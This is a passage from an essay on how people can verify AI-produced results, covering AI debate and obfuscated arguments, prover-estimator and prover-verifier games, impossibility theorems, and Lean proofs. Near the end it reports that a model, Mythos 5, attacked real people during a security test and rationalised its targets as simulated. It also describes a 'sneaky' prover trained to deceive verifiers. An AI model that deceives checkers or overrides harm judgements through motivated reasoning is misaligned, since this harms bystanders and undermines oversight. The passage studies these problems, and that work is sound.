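Marro and colleagues also compared surviving answers to the same question, using GPT-5.4 to look for contradictions. Of 3,779 pairs, 4.2% were incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. The true rate of surviving errors could be higher than these figures suggest, because models that share an error won't contradict each other.

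This approach helps the chief pharmacist because she doesn't have to read the scoring model's standard. If a critic points out that a summary gives the wrong dose, she can look up the dose and reject the summary, whatever score it received. So Premise 4 is too strong about rejecting summaries. She is in a weaker position when nobody finds anything wrong, because a summary may be bad in a way that only category 17 captures, and no critic could show her that flaw in terms she knows.

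### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, a more ambitious use of criticism in which two systems argue about an answer and a person judges who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a single step, which depends on how an outside library behaves. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

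Relying on a critic works if the critic can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* found, in tests with human debaters, that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. They called these obfuscated arguments.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, is itself prime. Both debaters can run a quick test and learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nearly all of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't say which, and a judge who examines a few ranges will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

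Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in the quick test. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. A dishonest debater could start with a plausible subclaim that had about an even chance of being false, build another on it, and continue until some were bound to be wrong. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

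An honest argument can look the same as a flawed one to a judge who checks only some of its steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them. If one step is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If every step is right, the judge also finds no mistake, but the other debater can still insist that there is one somewhere. More time would help with 1,000 steps, but not with an argument too long for anyone to check in full.

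### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The debaters are a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover splits a claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim further, and they continue until they reach something a person can judge.

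When the prover shows that one of the estimator's probabilities is wrong, it gains points and the estimator loses the same number. Larger errors are worth more points. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can reject the original claim and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the next error is at most one percentage point. The prover therefore can't gain much by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

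The guarantee holds only if an honest prover can split the question into subclaims and answer all of them correctly, and if people judge the final claims correctly. The estimator also needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The proven upper bound on how much more rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of $2^{30}$, or about a billion. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, and it assumes that training finds the right strategies.

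The most restrictive condition is stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the argument is 4-stable. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study could overturn the majority, and $\rho$ is 50.

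False claims should lose whether or not their arguments are stable, but true claims also lose if their only arguments are unstable. A mathematical proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is therefore poorly suited to this kind of debate. Lean is a better fit for such a proof because its kernel checks every step.

An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed it. They could do this because people could follow the argument for the protocol.

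In October 2026, four of the same researchers published a simpler version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One debater splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other can win by showing that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, as with the 50 studies. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there. If the first debater falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support a claim, at least a quarter of the studies listed as support must not support it, so a random pick from that list has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim. Over three rounds, the chance of following false subclaims to the end is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of doing so at least once.

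Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that, in general, no other protocol can do much better if it uses only people's answers to individual questions. Doing much better would require information about how people arrive at those answers.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, since it needs two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth. They describe a method in which a person or program questions a single AI and spot-checks its answers. One version works if a small fraction of wrong answers would not change the conclusion, a condition much like stability. The other needs the source of the answers to have a special mathematical structure, which human judgement may not have. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation.

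These protocols deal with arguments that are too long, but they all end in a question that a person can answer. Barnes and Christiano warned that such a question might not exist. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in something they couldn't justify to a layperson in checkable steps, because they rely on concepts and intuitions gained from experience. If an AI bases its verdict on a summary falling into category 17, splitting that claim into smaller ones helps only if some of them don't mention category 17.

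### Depending on experts

One objection is that people already rely on expertise they don't understand. Most patients can't follow their surgeon's reasoning, and the surgeon couldn't design the scanner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people depend on a human expert, somebody in the community understands, and others can question that person, dispute the answer and hold the expert to account. They argue that these checks are missing if no human understands an AI's result. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowing that something is true, but they think science should also aim at understanding.

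Questioning is useful mainly because other experts can do it. A patient who asks a surgeon to explain an operation may learn little, but another surgeon would notice a bad answer. Nobody at the hospital could recognize a bad answer about category 17. A language model can answer questions, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind its verdict. Accountability also works differently. Heidari and Mohseni note that current AI systems have no reputation to lose, although their developers can be held responsible.

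The reply is less convincing as a general rule about what people may accept. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how they know. If the nurse has usually been right, the ward staff should act on the warning, even though nobody, including the nurse, understands the method. The hospital could trust the scoring model in the same way, for the kinds of cases where the model has been right.

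A nurse's blind spot affects one ward, and the nurse on the next shift may not share it. But if 500 hospitals use the same model, they all have the same blind spot and can't discover it by comparing verdicts. That is a reason to keep using different methods even when one has the best record.

### What the impossibility results prove

The hospital might prefer a guarantee to a record. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, points out that any verifier that gave a guarantee would itself need verifying, as would the verifier of that verifier. Each extra check can raise our confidence but never make it complete. Yampolskiy counts human referees as verifiers, so the same limit applies to them. The pharmacist needs only good grounds for accepting the result, not certainty.

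Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, describes an agent by its sequence of inputs and actions, and a standard by the set of acceptable sequences. Jilk proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it will always meet the standard. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program, we could build an agent that runs it and meets the standard unless the program stops. A perfect checker of agents could therefore tell us whether every program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

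This rules out a single checker that works for *all* agents, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is impossible to verify. An agent that never does anything is easy to prove harmless, and con-leche has a proof that covers every possible input. Jilk also allows for a separate program that blocks any action that breaks the rules. A computer would have to be able to apply those rules, and following them wouldn't guarantee good consequences in the physical world.

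Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Having another general AI supervise the system doesn't help, because the same result applies to the supervisor. People can still, in principle, verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the calculation might be too long to finish.

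Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, but this goes further than the undecidability result supports. A system could be allowed to rewrite everything except a verified filter that all its actions must pass through. Its behaviour could then change a great deal while still obeying the rules the filter enforces. Jilk considers a similar arrangement and warns that it would restrict what the system could become, and that it may be hard to guarantee the filter stays in place.

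A theorem from 2025 sounds even more relevant. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- An *accurate* system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A *trusted* system is one that people assume to be accurate.
- A *human-level* system can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

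Let $A$ be a system that outputs a verdict on whether a given program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program $G$ that takes as input a program $P$ and a purported record $T$ of a run of $A$. If $T$ is a genuine record of $A$ reaching the verdict that $P$ always stops, $G$ runs $P$ on the input $(P, T)$ and then returns a different output from $P$'s. Otherwise $G$ stops at once.

If $A$ is accurate, $G$ always stops, because it runs $P$ only when $A$ has correctly found that $P$ always stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can therefore prove that $G$ always stops. But $A$ can never report this result. If it did, there would be a record $T_G$ of its doing so, and we could run $G$ on $(G, T_G)$. $G$'s output would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible. So $A$ has to return "don't know" on a question that people who trust it can settle in a few lines.

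People face puzzles like this too. A chief pharmacist can't truthfully sign the sentence "The chief pharmacist will never sign this sentence," because signing it would make it false. Her deputy can sign it truthfully, but that doesn't make her worse at pharmacy than he is. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result is a worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, so allowing occasional errors doesn't remove the limit.

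The theorem doesn't support the worry that results will be beyond human assessment. In the case it constructs, the people can settle a question that the AI can't. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone understands the system's standard or is justified in trusting it.

These results don't prevent the hospital from verifying its scoring model. The model's parameters are fixed and its summaries have a maximum length, so the number of cases is finite, though far too large to check one by one. It might be possible to prove some properties without checking every case, such as that removing a bleeding warning never raises a summary's score. The pharmacists would first have to decide which properties a good scoring model should have, and they can't derive that from a theorem about computation.

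## Proposals to tie verification to human practice

Pharmacists learn what makes a good drug summary largely from one another, by using summaries, arguing about them and correcting the bad ones. Some computer scientists and philosophers think that all verification, even the checking of mathematical proofs, depends on a practice like this. If they are right, an AI can do much of the work, but people have to keep control of part of the method. Proposals differ on which part people should control.

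### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) contains the best-known version of the argument. At the time, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by formally proving that each program met its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. They wanted these proofs to give programmers the confidence in their programs that mathematicians have in their theorems. De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians don't get their confidence from formal logic.

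In De Millo and colleagues' account, a proof begins as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, and writes it up if the colleague finds it interesting and believable. Referees read it, and then a wider audience does. Readers who believe it put it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalise the result and use it in other work. Each step is another chance to find an error, and a theorem that survives enough of them counts as established. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and say only a tiny fraction come to be believed by any sizeable group.

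In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese team of topologists announced contradictory results. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese team withdrew to reconsider only after a third team produced another proof that agreed with the Americans.

De Millo and colleagues thought that formal verifications could never go through this process because nobody would read them. A 300-line program might need a 20,000-line verification with no ideas worth borrowing. They also pointed out that people's requirements for a program are informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal too. They predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real-life program.

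Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year. He thought the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification, partly because it argued against only the most naive supporters of the idea.

In mathematics, machine checking has since succeeded on a scale that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. But they also distinguished algorithms, whose specifications are short and can stay the same for decades, from working software, whose specifications are longer and change more. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. The Riemann hypothesis is more like an algorithm, since its statement takes a few lines and has meant the same thing since 1859. A hospital's idea of a good drug summary is more like the payroll, because it has many exceptions and changes when new drugs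 arrive.

### The argument restated in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, returned to the subject after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. They call the release industrial pollution and make their case under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

Specification is the problem of getting the definitions right. Under Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed more than a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula applied to. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI-written definitions to contain similar hidden problems. They also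 predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

That prediction was wrong within the month, when several kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The worry about definitions has more support. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI had released in August. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements, which were all that people had to read, to 55.6 kilobytes, or one part in 380. But the statements contained 218 custom definitions, often in place of Mathlib's, and according to the project's records, AI agents had reviewed the whole development.

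Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about one of the ten, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes. A critic said that the constructed groups lacked a property the conjecture requires, a mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and some onlookers asked language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, which five mathematicians rewrote for human readers and published on the same day. Two cases can't establish that the rewriting made the difference, since one problem may have been harder to judge than the other. Still, a Lean proof did not end the Connes dispute, even though the statement it proved was only 223 lines long.

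Regress is the problem of who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton say that anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust the language model, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program's code isn't enough to trust it, because the tools that process the code could be compromised. They add that a single false lemma in a shared library would let people "prove" anything.

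A kernel rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, so they are wrong that people have to trust the language model. People do have to trust the other layers, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. But after repairing a fault, people can recheck the whole library, which nobody can do with all the journals.

Refereeing also has a regress, because only other referees can check a referee. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. After years of work, the referees were reportedly 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all the computations. In 2014, Hales and his collaborators completed a formal proof, using a computer to finish the checking that the referees could not.

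Utility concerns what a proof is good for if nobody can read it. DeMillo and Lipton answer that a paper is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. The mathematician David Bessis supports part of this. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The definitions were the real innovation, and other mathematicians went on to use them.

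But "effectively zero" is too low. Someone who knows a theorem is true can stop looking for counterexamples, and mathematicians now have a reason to search the Riemann proof for ideas. Fukui calls the gap between knowing a theorem is true and understanding why an "understanding debt". Three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, three mathematicians proposed a public project to produce a human-readable version. The social process continued, but much of it now came after the check.

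DeMillo and Lipton suggest that an AI company choose one result and send somebody to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts any reasonable abstract for a talk. The speaker would also defend the definitions and answer questions. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result. If it were used as a test of truth, the Riemann proof would have failed on the day of its release, because Levent Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the argument.

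### Keeping the statement or the checker in human hands

In the simplest proposal, people write the statement and leave the proof to machines. Fukui suggests a public registry of important open problems, each stated in Lean and reviewed before anyone tries to solve it. A collection called Formal Conjectures already does something like this. The people who write the statements would then do the most important part of a referee's job, often years before a proof is found.

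They would need to know what to look for, and Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the question it is meant to express. One is a change in the order of "for every" and "there is". Hales's project proved that inside a ball of radius $r$, the density of any packing is at most

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} + \frac{c}{r},$$

where $c$ can depend on the packing. According to a critic they cite, the intended statement needed one value of $c$ for all packings. With a separate $c$ for each, every packing gets close to the limit eventually, but no single radius is large enough for all of them. The kernel could not have pointed this out, because both versions are meaningful statements.

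Kallel and El Louadi think this review must always end in human judgement, because any formal version of the question would itself need checking. Their argument shows only that the review must end in an informal judgement, which a language model can also make. Whether people should accept the model's judgement depends on whether the model uses the words in the same sense as they do.

A second proposal is to let an AI build the checker, but only if the checker is small enough for people to read. The hospital could ask a model for a short program that compares each dose with an official list, instead of asking it whether a summary is safe. Two models could independently write the program from the same description, and the hospital could run both versions on its old summaries and look into every disagreement. An odd exception, such as a special rule for one manufacturer's tablets, would be much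 easier to spot in 200 lines of code than in a neural network.

Such a program can check doses, interactions and missing warnings. It can't detect sentences a busy doctor would misread unless somebody can reduce that judgement to a few readable rules. The hospital could use small programs wherever they work and have pharmacists judge the rest. Staff would then know exactly which verdicts still depended on judgement, though they would have no fewer summaries to read.

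### Recording reasons and admitting what nobody knows

Much of what a model has learned was never written down as a rule. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that reviews software. An engineer can look up the official documentation the AI cites, but not its habits of judgement, which may come from experts or from years of bad code on the internet.

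Liu and colleagues propose turning these habits into "Knowledge Objects". Each records a claim, the evidence for it, the cases it covers and who has checked it. In the hospital, a model that often failed summaries for elderly patients might produce the claim "ibuprofen summaries for people over 75 should mention kidney function". A pharmacist could check the evidence, limit the claim to certain doses and sign it. Other hospitals could reuse the claim without repeating her work.

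Like any explanation a model gives, the recorded claim may not describe what drives the model's verdicts. It would therefore be safer for the hospital to put the signed claims in a separate checklist than to treat them as a description of the model. Pharmacists would then have endorsed the checklist, wherever the ideas came from. Category 17 could not be added until someone described it in words.

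Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the assumption that nobody will fully understand the systems they depend on. Dykstra works on computer security, where attackers look for the gap between what a system does and what its defenders think it does. Partial understanding becomes *accountable* when it meets six conditions. For the hospital's scoring model, they might look like this:

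- *Scope and assumptions:* the model may score summaries about drugs that were in its training records, but not new drugs.
- *Evidence:* staff can inspect the 300 verdicts that pharmacists investigated, without relying on the model's account of them.
- *Responsibility:* the chief pharmacist has accepted the remaining risk by name.
- *Unknowns:* the record states that nobody knows what category 17 means.
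- *Action:* any ward pharmacist can withdraw a summary.
- *Maintenance:* if the model or the form of the summaries changes, the approval lapses until staff repeat the checks.

Dykstra also suggests testing whether such arrangements work. Auditors could secretly install a changed version of the model and measure how long it takes anyone to notice that the 300 checks no longer apply. The system that does the work also shouldn't control the evidence about it. If an AI writes a program, its tests, and the report that the tests are sufficient, the reviewer has only the AI's word.

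This proposal keeps people aware that they don't understand category 17, and so limits what they let the model decide, but it doesn't make the category any easier to understand. Dykstra is also sceptical of "human oversight" that consists of a person with an approval button, because that person adds nothing without the evidence, time and authority to refuse.

### Training models to be easier to check

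Another approach is to train a model so that people can check its answers themselves. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics problems. They first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to evaluate. They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier:

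1. The verifier studies a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier rounds and learns to predict which are correct.
2. The prover receives new problems with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, and the game repeats.

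Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. In the theoretical version of the game, the reward $r$ satisfies

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \quad\text{for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \quad\text{whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

Under the first condition, a helpful prover can never gain from a wrong solution, however convincing. Under the second, it gains more from correct solutions that the verifier finds easier to accept. The sneaky prover's role is to find the verifier's weaknesses, so that the verifier learns to check for mistakes rather than trust a confident tone.

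The researchers then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. These people had taken no part in the training, yet solutions that suited a small model also suited them. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising.

The helpful prover solved more problems than it had before the game, but fewer than a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". The training also needed problems with known answers, which a hospital doesn't have for most questions about its summaries. It also produced a model that became better at deceiving people, which would be dangerous outside a laboratory.

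Later contests between models have had somewhat different aims. *Rubric Armor* uses one to improve the standard rather than to make answers easier to read, and prover-estimator debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The finding that training models against a small verifier benefits people still rests mainly on one experiment, which used easy mathematics and models that are now long outdated.

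### Keeping people in charge of research

Some proposals cover whole fields instead of single results. In their October 2026 framework for science, Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is better than people at research and ask what people should still do. Under their two-part test, scientists should delegate a task to AI only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and keep the skills to do so. The second part is that decisions about which questions matter and what the findings mean should stay with people who have to answer for them.

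On skills, Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who had AI help while learning a new programming library later understood it less well, and had not saved much time. If a hospital left all its marking to a model, after ten years none of its pharmacists might be able to mark a summary unaided, so they couldn't tell whether the model had got worse.

Heidari and Mohseni would allow results that fail the first part of the test but label them "verified", keeping the word "understood" for findings that people can explain and challenge. A paper that relied on a merely verified finding would have to say so, and funders would pay people to explain the findings whose failure would do the most harm. They prefer rules that others can enforce. An examiner can find out whether a researcher can defend a hypothesis without an AI, but nobody can see whether the researcher thought of it before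 asking one.

In an emergency, research could proceed without people understanding it if the stakes were exceptional, the decision was made democratically and in public, and the results were given priority for later explanation. People would still decide what the research was for.

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of 2026, which, according to Heidari and Mohseni, bases its norms for AI on the value of understanding. The declaration also reserves credit for mathematical work to humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, and their criticism doesn't cast doubt on the proofs, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark because solving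 a problem is only a proxy for understanding.

Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that people and AI do AI research together. They want developers to measure how well a model collaborates with researchers, and to train it to collaborate at every stage, from choosing a problem to designing the benchmark used to judge the answer. People who help build a standard are more likely to know what it means and why it is there.

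Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer and faster than letting AI improve itself, but they report no experiment comparing the two. The claim about speed depends on people having something to contribute, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. If that happens, a team that waits for its human members to keep up will be slower than one that doesn't, and safety will be the only remaining argument for the proposal.

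### Which kinds of understanding each proposal secures

The table gives the highest degree of AI authorship at which each proposal could work.

| What people do | What they gain | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|
| Write the formal statement | A readable standard, and a justifiable one if the checker is sound | 2 |
| Allow only small checking programs | A repeatable and followable check | 2 |
| Record and sign claims | Readable and justifiable criteria | 3 |
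| Keep an account of what they don't understand | Justifiable use within stated limits | 4 |
| Train models for legibility | Answers that people can follow and check themselves | 2 |
| Require understanding and direction | Methods that a community can read and justify, and go on being able to | 3 |
| Do the research with AI | Readable and justifiable standards, if people keep up | 4, untested |

At the fourth degree, where the AI forms the concepts, Dykstra's proposal lets people use a standard they can't understand, and Weston and Foerster's might help them learn to understand it. The other proposals mostly exclude such standards, though Heidari and Mohseni's lets people use the results with a warning label.

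### Scarce, fallible and changing judges

All of these proposals need people's time. Kallel and El Louadi point out that if the experts in a field can spare $H$ hours a month and reviewing one result takes $a$ hours, they can review at most $H/a$ results a month. With 200 hours a month and 20 hours per review, they can review at most ten, however many the AI produces. OpenAI's August results cost less than $2,000 each in computing, so money is unlikely to limit how many results AI produces.

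People can make $a$ smaller by insisting on shared definitions, which they need to check only once. They can also leave most results unread. DeMillo and Lipton note that mathematicians have never had to read every manuscript, and Heidari and Mohseni would start with the most important findings. But results that nobody reads don't get assessed, and a hospital can't leave a summary unread if a doctor is waiting for it.

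Human judges also make mistakes, and a fluent explanation can change their minds. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover shows that training can make wrong answers harder for people to catch. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that people reach their own view before they see the AI's. Mathematicians often correct one another's mistakes, as De Millo and colleagues argue, but Fukui reports that errors in papers by Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, survived for years because people rarely check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians needed computers to check their work, and he spent his last years developing the foundations for this.

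Fukui's own experience suggests that the two kinds of checking work well together. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a sixty-page proof that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer's experience suggested that a gap was likely, and the reviewer proposed formalising the proof in Lean rather than looking for the mistake by hand. Doing so forced Fukui to write down an assumption that the paper had passed over, and Fukui could then see what was missing. The paper had treated "this polynomial is not the square of another polynomial" as if it meant "this polynomial never equals a square number". But $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of a polynomial, and it equals 1, a square number, when $t$ is 0.

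A further objection is that human practice changes over time and can go wrong for decades, so tying AI to the practice of any one period would preserve that period's mistakes. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia showed that he could solve cubic equations by winning a public contest of thirty problems, without revealing his method. *Nature* began to require referees' reports for every paper only in 1973. From the 1880s to the 1930s, Italian geometers published celebrated theorems on foundations that later mathematicians had to rebuild, and some of the theorems were false.

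The proposals don't have to rule out new practices. Heidari and Mohseni accept them, including ones that use AI, as long as people can still examine and contest the results. A harder problem is that AI may change the practice that is supposed to keep it in check. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn of "epistemic drift" and loss of skill as people come to rely on AI for knowledge. They want AI systems to be demonstrably competent and open to refutation, and they propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own abilities. The hospital could have a few pharmacists write and mark summaries without AI, so that it had something independent to compare the model with. If everyone had learned to judge summaries from the model, their agreement with it would be very weak evidence that its summaries were good.

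### Whether human judgement holds AI back

The most direct challenge to these proposals comes from Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which argues that an AI can't discover strategies that experts undervalue if those experts judge its actions in advance. Each proposal could therefore cause people to miss discoveries, and the legibility tax is a small measured example of such a loss. Weston and Foerster reply by quoting the essay's admission that learning from experience gives people fewer chances to intervene and so "requires a high bar of trust and responsibility".

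That reply identifies a risk but doesn't answer the point about discovery. A better answer is that people can judge results without judging the steps. AlphaZero found moves that grandmasters would not have played, but it still won or lost by human rules. The Riemann proof could use any argument, provided it ended in the statement people had written. Silver and Sutton's objection is strong against requiring people to follow every step, but much weaker against requiring them to understand what passing a check means.

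Category 17 is a harder case because it is part of the standard. If it does predict harm, pharmacists who refuse to use it until they understand it will miss some dangerous summaries, and patients will suffer. The hospital could instead judge the category by whether patients bleed less often when staff act on its warnings. Pharmacists understand that measure, and it doesn't restrict how the model sorts summaries.

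This works because the pharmacists and the model use the same definition of a good outcome. Suppose a later model proposed replacing "fewer bleeds" with a measure of patient welfare built from its own concepts, on the grounds that the pharmacists had been pursuing the wrong goal. The old outcome records couldn't resolve the dispute, because it would be about whether those records measured the right things. The pharmacists could refuse, but they might miss a real improvement. They could try to learn the new concepts alongside the model, as Weston and Foerster would advise, but they would still have to decide how to treat their patients in the meantime.

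## Proposals to rely on AI systems with aligned values

Most patients don't ask to approve their doctor's definition of a good outcome. They assume that the doctor wants roughly what they want and will tell them the truth. People might come to rely on AI systems in the same way. If the model that formed category 17 wants patients to be safe, perhaps the chief pharmacist can use the category without ever learning what it is. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

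1. The AI system that builds a verification method wants what people want from that method.
2. It is good at building such methods, and it reports honestly on how well they work.
3. People have good grounds for believing both of these things.

Therefore people have good grounds for accepting a result that passes, even if they can't read the method or say why it is sound.

If the argument works, premise 4 of the worry is false, because people would have another adequate ground for judging results.

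Plans to automate alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals and behavior people intend, depend on AI systems having something like aligned values. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, which would then help align more capable systems. The team would need training methods that kept working as models became more capable than their supervisors, checks on the finished system, and deliberate attempts to make the whole process fail. So even these advocates did not propose to trust the automated researcher's values without checking them.

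### Good aims and sound beliefs

A system with aligned values tries to achieve the right thing, but it may do so on the basis of false beliefs. A doctor might do anything for her patients and never lie to them, yet choose their drugs by consulting an oracle like the Azande's. Her prescriptions would be no better than chance, and a greedy doctor who reads clinical trials would save more lives.

Her honesty does help. A patient who asks how she chose the drug will hear about the oracle and can go elsewhere. Similarly, if an honest verifier failed summaries because of a mistaken belief about ibuprofen, it would disclose that belief, and the pharmacist could look up the studies. With category 17, an honest system might only be able to report that it has no words for the category and that the category has predicted harm in the past, which would still be useful. But even an honest system can report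 only the information it has about itself, and that may not include the real reasons for its verdicts.

Suppose the doctor also cares about the truth. She investigates every death to find out whether the oracle works, but each time she explains the failure away as the Azande did, and she feels that she has been thorough. Caring about the truth makes her look for mistakes, but her other beliefs determine which mistakes she can find. She would do better to agree in advance on a test that her critics also accept, such as comparing deaths among patients treated with and without the oracle, and to give up the oracle if it makes no difference.

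An advocate could reply that a fully aligned system would also have good judgement, since nobody, on reflection, wants a doctor who consults oracles. That is a reasonable use of "aligned", but it means that checking whether a system is aligned includes checking whether its standards of evidence are sound, which the chief pharmacist hoped to avoid doing.

In practice it can also be hard to tell a false belief from a bad aim. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, with its usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test, through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations.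 The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

Harmless aims combined with a mistaken belief do not seem to fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names "motivated reasoning" as one of the alignment problems behind this incident and three earlier ones. A system trying to finish its task may adopt whatever belief would make finishing it acceptable. So when a verifier has an odd belief, the pharmacist should ask whether that belief makes the verifier's own task easier.

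### Verifying that a system is aligned

People who rely on an AI system's values need a way to find out what those values are. That is another verification method, and people must be able to assess it. If an AI built it, they need to know whether *that* AI was aligned, and so on.

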